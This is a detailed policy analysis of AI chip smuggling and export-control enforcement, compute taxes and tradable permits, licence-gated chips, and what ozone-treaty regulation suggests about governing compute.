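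The Chip Security Act was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*), and by November the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 4 December Eastland reported that congressional leaders had cleared it for the final version with few changes. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The Commerce Department would then have to write the detailed requirements.

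Informants could raise the detection rate sooner. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House. The bill would pay whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines that result from their information. A $200 million fine would bring a reward of $20 million to $60 million, which is more than most smugglers could pay an employee to keep quiet.

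Inspections and prosecutions depend on BIS's budget. In June 2025 CNAS put that budget at $191 million, including about $55 million for enforcement. The White House had asked Congress to increase the total to $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The increase of $122 million is less than the $140 million that smugglers had probably made from three reported cases. If the tariff on licensed H200 sales did raise about $600 million, it could have paid for the increase almost five times over.

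### Raising the loss

American law already allows heavy penalties. The owner of Earthmade faces up to 50 years in prison if convicted on all counts, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. CNAS estimated that several cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

A $200 million fine would be large enough to make smuggling unprofitable. One of those cases was an order for 2,400 H100s at $120 million. At Nvidia's official server prices, the chips would have cost the smuggler $84 million to $90 million, leaving a gain of $30 million to $36 million. With that fine, the smuggler would expect to lose money if the chance of having to pay it were above about 15%. Epoch AI's central estimate of the detection rate is higher than that. But smuggling is often detected years later, and a shell company may have no money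 left to pay the fine.

The Justice and Commerce departments had counted 17 defendants in six investigations by November 2026. They also claimed that penalties in export-control cases had risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, according to Business Today. By comparison, journalists in 2024 counted between 70 and 100 sellers in China, where American prosecutors cannot reach them.

A refundable deposit would avoid the difficulty of collecting fines. The buyer would pay it when importing a chip and get it back, perhaps in yearly instalments, by showing that the chip was still where it should be. A smuggler who moved the chip would lose the deposit without a trial.

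If inspectors notice every missing chip, the deposit needs to be only as large as the smuggler's gain, since the smuggler is certain to lose it. For an H200, that gain is the premium of $13,500. If inspectors notice only half of the missing chips, the deposit has to be $27,000. Honest buyers would lose only the use of the money while it is held. At an interest rate of 5%, a $13,500 deposit would cost them $675 per chip each year.

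The deposit becomes hard to justify for the newest chips. Matching the premium on a B300 in April 2026 would have required a deposit of about $56,000, on a chip that cost about $69,000 as part of a server. At the asking prices in November, the deposit would have had to be about $345,000, which few data centres could afford. A deposit also requires the same location checks or inspections as the other remedies, and rules for chips that fail or change hands.

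For a real cloud business, losing access to future chips may be worse than a fine. Nvidia can cut off a buyer without going to court, and it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. But a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments for eight more months, according to a New York Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. A ban also has little effect on a shell company that planned to make only one purchase.

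### Shrinking the gain

A change in the rules for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, gives some evidence that legal supply reduces smuggling. The United States restricted the chip in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China during those months, and says demand for grey-market chips appeared to fall when the restriction ended. China then limited H20 imports, so it is unclear whether the fall lasted.

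Replacing smuggled chips with legal ones may defeat the purpose of the controls. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers delivered 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. If ten approved Chinese buyers each received the 100,000 H200s that their American licences reportedly allow, they would gain about twice that much compute.

Chips made in China could also reduce what buyers will pay smugglers, but not soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. American controls on chipmaking equipment are partly responsible for this low output, so they help keep smugglers' gains high.

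Congress may push the premium on smuggled chips higher. The defence bill also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes together with the Chip Security Act, smugglers will face a greater risk of detection but can also expect buyers to keep paying a large premium.

Making smuggled chips less useful would reduce the gain from smuggling without giving China more compute. Nvidia already refuses to service or support diverted systems. Foster plans to propose a much stronger measure in 2027, which would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before connecting. If that worked, a smuggled chip would be worth little to its buyer, even if the chance of detection were small. It would also give whoever controlled the licences power over data centres around the world, which foreign customers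 might not accept.

### Why renting escapes controls on shipments

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends its data and instructions to the data centre and gets results or a trained model back. It receives no goods, so customs officers have nothing to inspect, and a location signal correctly shows that the chip is in Malaysia.

MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* describes a letter in which Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The smuggling estimates understate how much controlled compute Chinese companies have used because they exclude such arrangements, most of which were legal until BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026.

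Renting also limits what smugglers can charge. In April 2026 a B300 server cost 7 million yuan to buy in China and up to 190,000 yuan a month to rent on a one-year contract. A company that needed the server for only a year could save about two-thirds of the purchase price by renting. If the remote-access rule makes renting abroad harder, some of those customers will look for smuggled chips instead.

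This may already have begun. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule and that a dealer, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to the rule. Ferreira's $3.4 million asking price dates from the same week. A few vendors' accounts from the first ten days are weak evidence of a lasting change, and dealers have an incentive to overstate demand.

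Tracking the chips does not tell officials who is renting them or how much computing power each customer uses.

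## How would a compute tax or a market in compute permits work?

A government that wants to tax compute or cap its use has to choose what to count. It could count chips, the arithmetic operations they perform in training or inference, the electricity that data centres use, or the tokens that AI companies sell. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models read and write.

| What the government counts | Who pays or needs permission | What supporters propose | Main aim |
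|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Whoever builds or buys them | Auctioned permits, purchase licences | Slower growth, wider distribution of income |
| Training operations | Developers of the largest models | Permits weighted by risk | Safety |
| Inference operations | Companies that run models | Free tradable permits | Lower energy use, more competition |
| Tokens sold | Companies that sell AI services | Sales tax | Revenue, distribution |
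| Electricity | Data centres | Tax per kilowatt-hour | Lower energy use, revenue |

Electricity is the easiest to measure, because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. They warn that such taxes may lead companies to look for places with lower tax rates.

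An electricity tax would probably do little to slow AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) cites a proposal for a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. An H100 running all year uses about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, excluding cooling, based on power figures from Sastry and colleagues. Its owner would pay about $570 a year in tax for a chip that cost $25,000 or more.

### Does dearer compute make AI safer?

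A tax on compute leaves developers with less of it for building powerful systems, but also with less for making them safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this trade-off. In their model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. For each developer:

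performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

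When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so θ must be greater than 1. Two developers each have an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, so the chance that both avoid it is 64%. A tax then makes each developer halve its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 2, the chance that both avoid disaster rises to 72%, because weaker systems are much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to 59%, because the lost safety work outweighs the benefit of weaker systems.

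Jensen and colleagues have little evidence about which case is realistic. To illustrate how cheaper compute might increase safety, they mention one study in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size.

They also considered charging developers different prices, such as by subsidising one company's cloud computing. A small subsidy can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can use its subsidised compute for safety. But the large subsidy has this effect only if developers care about winning and not about how advanced the winning system is. A developer that wanted the most powerful system possible might keep spending on performance after its rivals had given up.

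Choosing whom to subsidise is difficult even in the model. Suppose one developer is twice as productive at improving performance, and the government can halve the price of compute for either. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the stronger developer is best, since a bigger lead lets it spend more on safety. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is best. Subsidising a developer that is only slightly more cautious than its rival can backfire, because the rival takes less care over safety to keep up.

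Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of values and checked that each pattern held, but they did not prove these results mathematically. In the model, developers can't quit the race, so it doesn't cover a tax high enough to drive some of them out.

A government could exempt compute used for safety research from the tax. Developers would then have a reason to label other research as safety research, and Gan acknowledged that the two are hard to tell apart.

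### Should a tax count operations or tokens?

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, want a tax for a different reason. They worry that AI will replace workers and reduce the income taxes that governments depend on. They propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI services at the point of sale. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents on a $1 sale. It would apply to final consumers but not to businesses that use AI to produce something else.

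The main alternative is a tax on the operations that chips perform, often called a FLOP tax after "floating-point operation". Irwin and colleagues concede that it may be easier to audit, but argue that it would raise less from the same output as models became more efficient. A company that halved the operations needed to write 1,000 tokens would pay half the tax on them.

This argument works for a fixed charge per token, but not necessarily for the percentage they propose. Suppose a company sells a million tokens for $10 and pays $1 in tax. It then halves the number of operations it needs to produce them, and competition forces it to halve its price. A 10% token tax would now raise 50 cents, as would the tax on operations, while a fixed charge of $1 per million tokens would still raise $1.

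A fixed charge, however, requires a reliable count of tokens. The same sentence can contain a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language. A company could also under-report its count or conceal the tokens that a model uses to reason before it answers. Irwin and colleagues suggest that cloud providers first check the count from outside the model. If that fails, the company would pay a standard amount based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself. The first two methods are unsolved research problems, so auditors would currently need access to the model, which raises concerns about trade secrets.

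With a percentage tax, authorities could check a company's sales instead of its tokens, as they do for other sales taxes, but they would miss any services it gives away.

A developer can avoid a local tax on operations by running its models in another country, but it owes the token tax wherever its customers are. Greece could tax AI services sold to Greeks even if every chip involved were in Virginia. Collecting the money might still be difficult. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, since threats would be less effective against a market as large as the European Union.

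A business can escape the token tax by running a freely available model on its own chips, because it then buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues would find such businesses through registries of advanced chips and monitoring in the hardware. But a government that knew where all the chips were could tax them directly.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, doubt that a token tax would keep raising money. In their model, AI software eventually becomes abundant while the computers and robots it runs on remain scarce. Most income from automation then goes to the owners of the hardware, so a tax on AI services raises little money. This is a theoretical prediction about an economy very different from today's. They accept that a token tax could reduce inequality in the short run.

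Both taxes would fall on harmless uses of AI. This is a serious objection to a tax meant to reduce danger but a weaker one to a tax meant to raise revenue, since ordinary sales taxes also fall on harmless goods. A token tax could still discourage useful services. Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI companies with low revenue and could delay the tax until AI profits became very large.

### Free permits for running models

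Bornstein and Bedi's permit scheme is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete. It covers only inference, because they fear that a cap on all compute would harm research. Each large AI company would receive free allowances every year according to a formula:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the energy a reasonably efficient company needs per operation. The assistance factor lets the regulator give more allowances to companies that use clean power and fewer to those that abuse a monopoly. Suppose two companies each receive allowances for 100 units of energy. One needs 80 and can sell the spare 20 or save them for a later year. The other needs 120 and must buy 20 more.

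The allowances are free because companies might otherwise move abroad to avoid paying for them, a problem that Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage".

They also offer a proof that companies would use fewer operations. They assume that a company gains less from each additional operation and pays a constant cost, a, for it. Without permits, its best number of operations is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k + 1))

where k describes how quickly extra operations improve the model's performance. If permits cost b per operation, the best number becomes

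x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

This is always smaller when b is positive. For example, if k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, the company cuts its operations from 10 units to about 7.1, or by 29%. The number of free allowances doesn't appear in the formula because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. The permit price therefore discourages use just as a tax of the same amount would.

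But the proof covers a single year, and the scheme bases allowances on a company's past computing, so a company that performs more operations this year can expect more free allowances later. Bornstein and Bedi mention existing carbon schemes that set the benchmark at 90% of average efficiency. If this means an average company gets back 0.9 allowances for each one it uses, the real price of a permit is only a tenth of b, ignoring interest. In the example, the company would then cut its operations by about 5% instead of 29%.

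The formula also sets no fixed limit on the total number of allowances. If every company doubled its operations, the regulator would have to issue twice as many allowances or lower the benchmark. The scheme would reward companies for using less energy per operation, as intended, but it could not be relied on to slow the growth of AI.

Bornstein and Bedi point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that produced competitive models at much lower cost while American export controls limited its access to chips. They take this as evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. Greater efficiency helps a government worried about energy use, but it is a problem for one that limits compute to keep dangerous abilities out of reach, because developers may need less compute to reach them.

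### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes permits for training instead. A regulator would decide which training runs are large enough to be high-stakes and cap the compute available for them. Developers would buy permits and could trade them. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier, so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

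Suppose two developers each plan a run of 100 units of compute, and a permit costs $1 million. The evaluators give the first developer a weight of 0.8 and the second a weight of 1.5.

| | Weight | Permits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 0.8 | 80 | $80 million |
| Second developer | 1.5 | 150 | $150 million |
| Second developer with better safeguards | 0.8 | 80 | $80 million |

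The second developer pays $70 million more for a run of the same size, so it saves money if it can match the first developer's safeguards for less than that. A uniform tax on compute does not reward developers for improving their safeguards.

Suppose the regulator issues only 200 permits. The two runs need 230, so at least one developer must shrink its run, improve its safeguards or wait. If the second developer lowers its weight to 0.8, both runs need only 160 permits. The remaining 40 would cover another 50 units of compute at the same weight. The cap therefore limits risk-weighted compute, and total compute can rise as safeguards improve.

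This makes sense only if the weights are accurate. On a run of 100 units, reducing the weight by 0.1 saves $10 million, so developers would have good reason to lobby evaluators or look for lenient ones. Christoph compares the weights to banking rules that require more capital for riskier loans, and admits that banks game those rules too.

Christoph would rely on random audits and rising penalties instead of watching every run. In the example, the first developer would save $80 million by training without permits. If auditors catch one such run in ten, the loss from being caught must exceed $720 million to deter the developer. A large developer could pay this, unlike most chip smugglers, and would find it harder to disappear.

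#### Splitting a run to stay below the limit

Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. If training runs of more than 100 units of compute need permits, a developer might use 70 units to train one model and then 50 units to train a second model on the first one's answers, a method called distillation. Neither run needs a permit, although the finished model took 120 units in total.

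*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses in developing its final system, partly to close this loophole. The regulator would then count all 120 units. It would still need to find out whether two companies had secretly shared the work, just as BIS has to decide which data centres are linked.

A developer could also try to spread training over ordinary phones and computers, but probably not in secret. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. This would become easier if production of consumer devices grew rapidly.

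#### Privacy and harmless training

Christoph warns that governments could use the monitoring for a permit scheme to spy on private research. Cloud providers already record how many hours each customer uses a chip, so auditors could check the size of a training run without reading its data. Setting the risk weight would require more access, because evaluators would have to test the model and its safeguards.

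Christoph also concedes that "Compute is not harm". A large model that predicts the weather might use as much compute as one that could help design a weapon. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk but a good initial filter, because it can be measured early and tends to rise with a model's capabilities and risks. Under Christoph's scheme, the developer of the weather model could ask for a low weight and so pay little for permits, but it would still bear the cost and delay of an evaluation.

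### Auctioned permits for chips and robots

Larsen and colleagues (2026) propose a permit market for hardware in "Plan A", a scenario for how countries might manage the arrival of AI more capable than humans. Under its main terms, as quoted by Growiec and colleagues, countries agree to confine AI-run industry to special zones and cap production of robots and compute to improve safety. Each government sells permits to the highest bidders, who may trade them, and distributes the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

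The cap would still allow very fast growth. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a commentary that quotes the scenario, countries limit production to four times the previous year's level. In 2032 the American limit is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times the number of H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The computing power of chips sold has recently grown about 2.5 times a year, so a fourfold limit would not have restricted sales. It matters in the scenario only because AI-run factories could grow much faster.

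Rodriguez and Cox instead describe the limit as one doubling a year, which would have restricted recent growth. The two descriptions imply very different policies.

The scenario puts the price of a permit at about $200,000 per robot. If the 80 million robots were one year's production and all their permits sold at that price, the government would collect $16 trillion, or roughly $47,000 for every American. The commentary suggests that the price would be even higher under the plan's assumptions. These figures are guesses about a hypothetical economy, but they show why it would matter so much whether the government auctioned permits or gave them away.

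Growiec and colleagues regard the scheme as a tax on hardware combined with a basic income. They think it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax on capital, because companies must buy the permits before they build anything. If officials monitor the zones closely, a factory that needs a permit for each chip has fewer chances to cheat than an owner who already has chips and can hide the income they earn or move them abroad.

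One objection is that the cap would enrich whoever controls the permits. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes the criticism that the plan "creates state-administered scarcity rents", and replies that the plan would greatly reduce AI companies' profits. Both claims can be true, because the auction would give most of the rent to the government. The public benefits only if the government passes that money on, as the plan intends.

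The richest companies could buy most of the permits at auction. A dominant developer might pay more than a permit is worth to its own business to keep chips away from a competitor. Giving out free permits based on past use has a similar problem, because established companies would start with the most permits and new ones with few or none.

A regulator could limit the share of permits that any one company may own, make unused permits expire, or reserve some for new companies. Federal Trade Commission staff similarly advised the EPA to keep the power to reassign hoarded ozone allowances. Such limits may stop the company that could make the best use of the chips from buying them, but a government worried about the size of a single developer's cluster may accept this drawback.

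### Chips that need a licence to run

A chip could require a digital licence to run at full speed, much like the operating licence that Bill Foster plans to propose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work.

The chip contains a meter that tracks its use, for instance by counting the cycles of its internal clock. The owner obtains a licence, a small digital file that permits a certain amount of computing. When the chip has used up this amount, it slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence. Intel already sells a version of this idea, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock some functions of its chips.

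To prevent forgery, the issuer signs each licence with a secret digital key, and the chip checks the signature. Each licence names one chip, so the owner cannot use it on another. Licences also have serial numbers, and the chip rejects any licence older than the last one it used.

Short licences could make a smuggled chip worth little to its buyer. Suppose a $30,000 chip provides equally valuable service every day for five years, and each licence lasts 30 days. If the issuer refuses to renew the licence after the chip is smuggled, the buyer gets at most 30 days of full-speed use, worth about $500. Officials would still need to learn that the chip had moved, perhaps through location checks, or require owners to prove where it was before each renewal.

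The same mechanism could enforce a tax or a quota. Selling the licences at a fixed price would tax operations, while issuing a limited number and letting owners trade them would create a permit market. The meter would also count computing by businesses that run models on their own chips, which a token tax misses.

The main technical difficulty is that the owner has the chip and, with enough time and equipment, could tamper with the meter or disable the part that slows the chip down. Security features have traditionally protected a chip's owner from outsiders, but here the owner might be the attacker. O'Gara and colleagues say the protection would have to be unusually reliable, because a state or large developer might gain a great deal by defeating it. They suggest several layers of defence, including chips that disable themselves when someone tampers with them.

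A meter that counts only clock cycles would reveal little about the owner's work. The chip would not have to send out its data or its model, although the number of licences requested would show roughly how much computing the owner does. Such a meter could not distinguish medical research from a dangerous training run. Measuring the traffic between chips could help distinguish large training runs, but would reveal more about what the owner is doing.

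Smaller licences give the issuer more control but create more work for the owner. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each on a 30-day licence, would need more than 3,000 renewals a day. An error or a cyberattack at the issuer could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI laboratories. The system would also not cover chips already sold without it.

### Licensing purchases across borders

Several countries could also agree to license purchases of AI chips. Before shipping, a chipmaker would check that the buyer had a licence from its own government or an international agency, and would record the sale in a shared registry. Inspectors could later compare the registry with the chips in the buyer's data centre. A company would face the same rules in every member country and could lose its supply of chips if it moved outside the group.

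Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, considers how control over compute could support international institutions, including ones modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One purpose would be to assure governments that nobody is secretly carrying out a large training run. A registry of chip purchases would help, but like location tracking, it would not show how the chips were used.

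Digital licences could fill part of this gap, but few governments would want to depend on a single foreign issuer. O'Gara and colleagues suggest research into licences issued jointly by several parties. For example, a chip might accept a licence only if two of three governments had signed it. No single government could then shut down another's data centres, but any two could do so by refusing to sign.

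## Which lessons from ozone regulation carry over to compute?

Several writers on AI cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent for controlling compute, but nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of ozone taxes, quotas and licences with controls on chips. Except where an author is named, the comparisons below are inferences from the records of ozone regulation and chip controls.

CFC production was concentrated, and AI chip production is too. *What does it take to ban a thing?*, an online essay about past bans, quotes an account in which 18 companies made most of the world's CFCs in the early 1980s and DuPont made about a quarter. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a commentary from If Anyone Builds It on a draft treaty against superintelligent AI, gives TSMC about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Scher (2025) guesses in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development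 of Superintelligence?* that only about three factories make the logic chips for AI.

| Feature | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 18 companies made most CFCs | One company makes most of the advanced logic chips |
| Unit | Weight × ozone-depletion potential | Total processing performance (TPP) or H100-equivalents |
| Value per kilogram | About $18 to $44 | About $2,200 in a server, more if loose |
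| Substitutes | Other chemicals that did much less damage | Better algorithms or rival chips, which keep the danger |
| Durability | Each use depletes the supply | Each chip works for years |
| Who is harmed | People everywhere, including in the producing country | Disputed: rivals, bystanders or everyone |
| Rivalry between states | Mostly commercial | Commercial and military |

Who is harmed affects how willing countries are to cooperate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) points out that CFCs hurt people who had no part in making or buying the appliances that contained them, and argues that AI could also harm bystanders, for example through the emissions of data centres. But a country that released CFCs also thinned the ozone layer over its own people, whereas a government that mainly fears AI in a rival's hands expects to gain from having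 more chips itself.

### What a kilogram is worth

The table compares CFC-12 in 30-pound cylinders with H100 chips. The later cylinder price uses the black-market rate of $20 a pound, and the weights of the server and the single chip are rough assumptions.

| Item | Price | Weight | Value per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 cylinder, September 1995 | $242 | 13.6 kg, without the cylinder | $18 |
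| CFC-12 cylinder, after the ban | $600 | 13.6 kg, without the cylinder | $44 |
| Server with eight H100s | $290,000 | 130 kg | $2,200 |
| One H100 on its circuit board | $25,000 | 2 kg | $12,500 |

A kilogram of AI server is worth about 50 times as much as a kilogram of black-market CFC-12. To gain $1 million at $15 a pound, a CFC smuggler had to move about 2,200 cylinders, or 30 tonnes of refrigerant. Eight H100 servers, weighing about a tonne in total, brought in the same gain when they sold in China for $130,000 each above their official price.

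Smuggled chips may still be bulky in total. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2024 and 2025 add up to about 449,000 chips, which would weigh about 7,300 tonnes in eight-chip servers. By comparison, officials thought roughly 9,000 tonnes of refrigerant had entered the United States illegally in 1996. Shipments of this size need freight companies and customs declarations, which leave investigators far more records to check than loose chips in hand luggage do.

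Value per kilogram affects how easily smugglers can hide a shipment, but the mark-up determines whether confiscation deters them. After the ban, CFC refrigerant that cost less than $2 a pound abroad sold for at least $13, so smugglers could lose about 85% of their shipments and still break even. Smugglers selling H100 servers at a 50% mark-up could lose only a third. Seizures should therefore deter chip smugglers more than they deterred CFC smugglers, except when a shortage pushes the mark-up to several hundred percent, as it apparently did for B300 servers in November 2026.

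### Stock and flow

CFCs are used up, so a limit on new supply soon limits their use. The American stockpile at the time of the ban was enough for roughly three to six years of demand, and it shrank each time a car's air conditioner was recharged. AI chips are not used up by running, so a limit on new supply would not limit their use in the same way.

Fast growth makes this worse for a regulator, because most of the chips in use are new. If the computing power sold grows by a factor of g each year and every chip lasts L years, the share of capacity still working t years after production stops is

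(1 − g^−(L − t)) / (1 − g^−L)

With the recent growth factor of 2.5, the installed stock shrinks slowly at first and then suddenly.

| Years after production stops | Capacity left if chips last three years | Capacity left if chips last five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 64% | 95% |
| 3 | None | 85% |
| 4 | None | 61% |
| 5 | None | None |

*If Anyone Builds It* puts the life of an AI chip at "only a few years". The rising price of old A100 servers in China suggests that it may be longer during a shortage. Algorithms also improve. If they cut the compute needed for a task to a third of its previous level each year, then three years after production stopped completely, a stock of chips that last five years could do about 23 times as much as at the start.

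Chips are in one way easier to regulate than CFCs, because a government that can reach a data centre can switch off its chips the same day. Governments cannot recall CFCs from the atmosphere, and Jehn, in a blog post on the Montreal Protocol, notes that old refrigerators keep releasing more. Switching off chips does not undo the training they have already done, though, and a finished model can run on a few chips elsewhere.

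Location also matters less for chips than for refrigerants. A repair shop in Ohio had to have refrigerant shipped from Malaysia before using it, but a Chinese developer can use chips there remotely. A cap on chip production or imports therefore needs to come with controls on installed chips and on who rents them. The American remote-access rule of November 2026 is a start, since it covers foreign data centres that begin serving restricted customers after the chips arrive.

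Treaty proposals for AI already focus more on existing chips than on new production. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include a registry of chip locations and only two cap production. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, limited production and trade without tracking the chemicals in use. Only one of the eight proposals would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

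### Weights, old stock and imported products

The Montreal Protocol's weights for ozone damage, described in the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, let each country give up whichever chemical was easiest to replace. A regulator can weight chips by total processing performance (TPP), but this measures computing power, not harm. A kilogram of CFC-12 does the same damage whoever releases it, while the harm from a chip depends on who uses it and what software they run.

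The choice of measure also affects which chips companies design, as when Nvidia made chips with slower links for China. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests defining controlled chips by computing density, memory bandwidth or benchmark performance, each of which could rank the same chips differently. The weights would need regular revision. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that governments may have to monitor more compute as dangerous activities come to require less of it.

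When the American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals rose, businesses also owed the increase on stocks they already held, so they gained less by buying early. A chip tax would also give buyers a reason to stock up. At 5% interest, buying a $30,000 chip a year early would cost $1,500 and avoid a $6,000 tax, though the buyer would have an older model.

For existing stock, the direct equivalent of the ozone tax would be a tax on chips in dealers' warehouses. Taxing chips already in data centres would go further, since the ozone tax did not apply to refrigerant inside people's cars. Manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a charge of $6,000 on each would come to $120 billion, about $85 billion of it from five companies. The owners would object that they had bought the chips under the old rules, and the tax could no longer affect how many they had bought.

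An annual charge would avoid some of these problems. A $6,000 tax spread over five years would be $1,200 a year for each chip in use, regardless of when the owner bought it. Owners could no longer avoid the tax by buying early, and they would have a reason to retire chips that were barely worth running. The charge would fail if the government did not know where the chips were, or if owners could move them abroad and rent them back.

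#### Charging imports for the compute behind them

Congress taxed imported electronics for the CFCs used to make them. A similar tax on compute would charge foreign AI services for the chips used to train and run them. Suppose a domestic developer pays $6,000 in tax on each of 10,000 chips, or $60 million. If the chips last five years, a three-month training run on all of them uses a twentieth of their life and accounts for $3 million of the tax. A foreign rival would owe $3 million for an equivalent run.

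Collecting this money is harder than taxing a laptop. The charge for training is 30 cents per customer if there are ten million customers and $3 if there are one million, but nobody knows the number in advance. The developer may not disclose how much compute it used, though a high default charge could encourage disclosure, as it apparently did for CFCs. But if the developer gives the model away online, there is no sale to tax or shipment to inspect.

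Some existing rules depend on how a product was made or what it contains. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that American suppliers need a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models for restricted companies. The rule also covers American parts in foreign-made equipment, however small their share. It controls technology leaving a country, whereas the ozone tax applied to products entering one. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the ozone tax because it keeps non-compliant AI systems out of the EU market, but it does not impose a charge on their compute.

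### Following chips from sale to sale

Officials stopped some illegal shipments of ozone-depleting chemicals by checking export licences against import licences. A chip shipment could likewise require an export licence from the seller's government and an import licence from the buyer's. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry in which owners record each chip's location and update the entry at every sale.

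Chips suit this system better than chemicals do. One tonne of CFC-12 looks like any other, but manufacturers can give each chip its own number. Belfield proposes starting with unique identifiers and a registry, then adding random audits and records of every transfer. An inspector who finds a chip could then look up its last legal owner.

The system fails if the receiving government wants the goods. Importing chips that the United States has banned from export to China is not an offence in China, so Chinese officials have little reason to report them. China's own import licences exist to reduce its reliance on American technology, not to help BIS. Matching licences would be more useful in countries such as Malaysia, which chips pass through on their way to China. Even without shared licences, comparing Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade revealed a $3.2 billion gap.

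#### Used chips and other exemptions

Smugglers exploited the exemptions for recycled CFCs by passing off new CFCs as recycled. A rule that covered only new chips would create the same loophole, and the second-hand market will grow as data centres replace millions of older chips. Regulators could avoid this by applying the same licence or tax status to a chip for its whole life. Serial numbers make it difficult to disguise a new chip as a used one, but smugglers could report working chips as scrapped and then sell them. Owners would therefore have to prove they had destroyed a chip before removing it from the registry.

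It is harder to decide whether to regulate small owners. Scher's treaty would not cover holdings below about eight H100-equivalents, which he says cost $200,000 to $300,000. This would exempt most individuals, but a dealer could also avoid the rules by splitting a large stock among many shell companies.

Jehn describes how an exemption made in good faith can also weaken a rule. Members of the Protocol originally allowed exceptions for essential uses with no good alternative. After lobbying by American farmers, they also allowed exceptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, where banning it would cause "significant market disruption". This delayed its phase-out by several years, although farmers could replace it relatively easily. Almost any large user of AI could claim that losing chips would disrupt a market, so a compute treaty with a similar exemption might restrict very little.

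### Getting countries to join

The Protocol's limits on trade with non-members gave countries a reason to join. Jehn explains that the limits covered the chemicals, products containing them, and products made with them.

Belfield proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries with AI rules certified by an international agency could import advanced chips. *If Anyone Builds It* also favours selling chips only to treaty members. It would at first let non-members rent monitored chips in member countries, but suggests banning this if necessary. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms.

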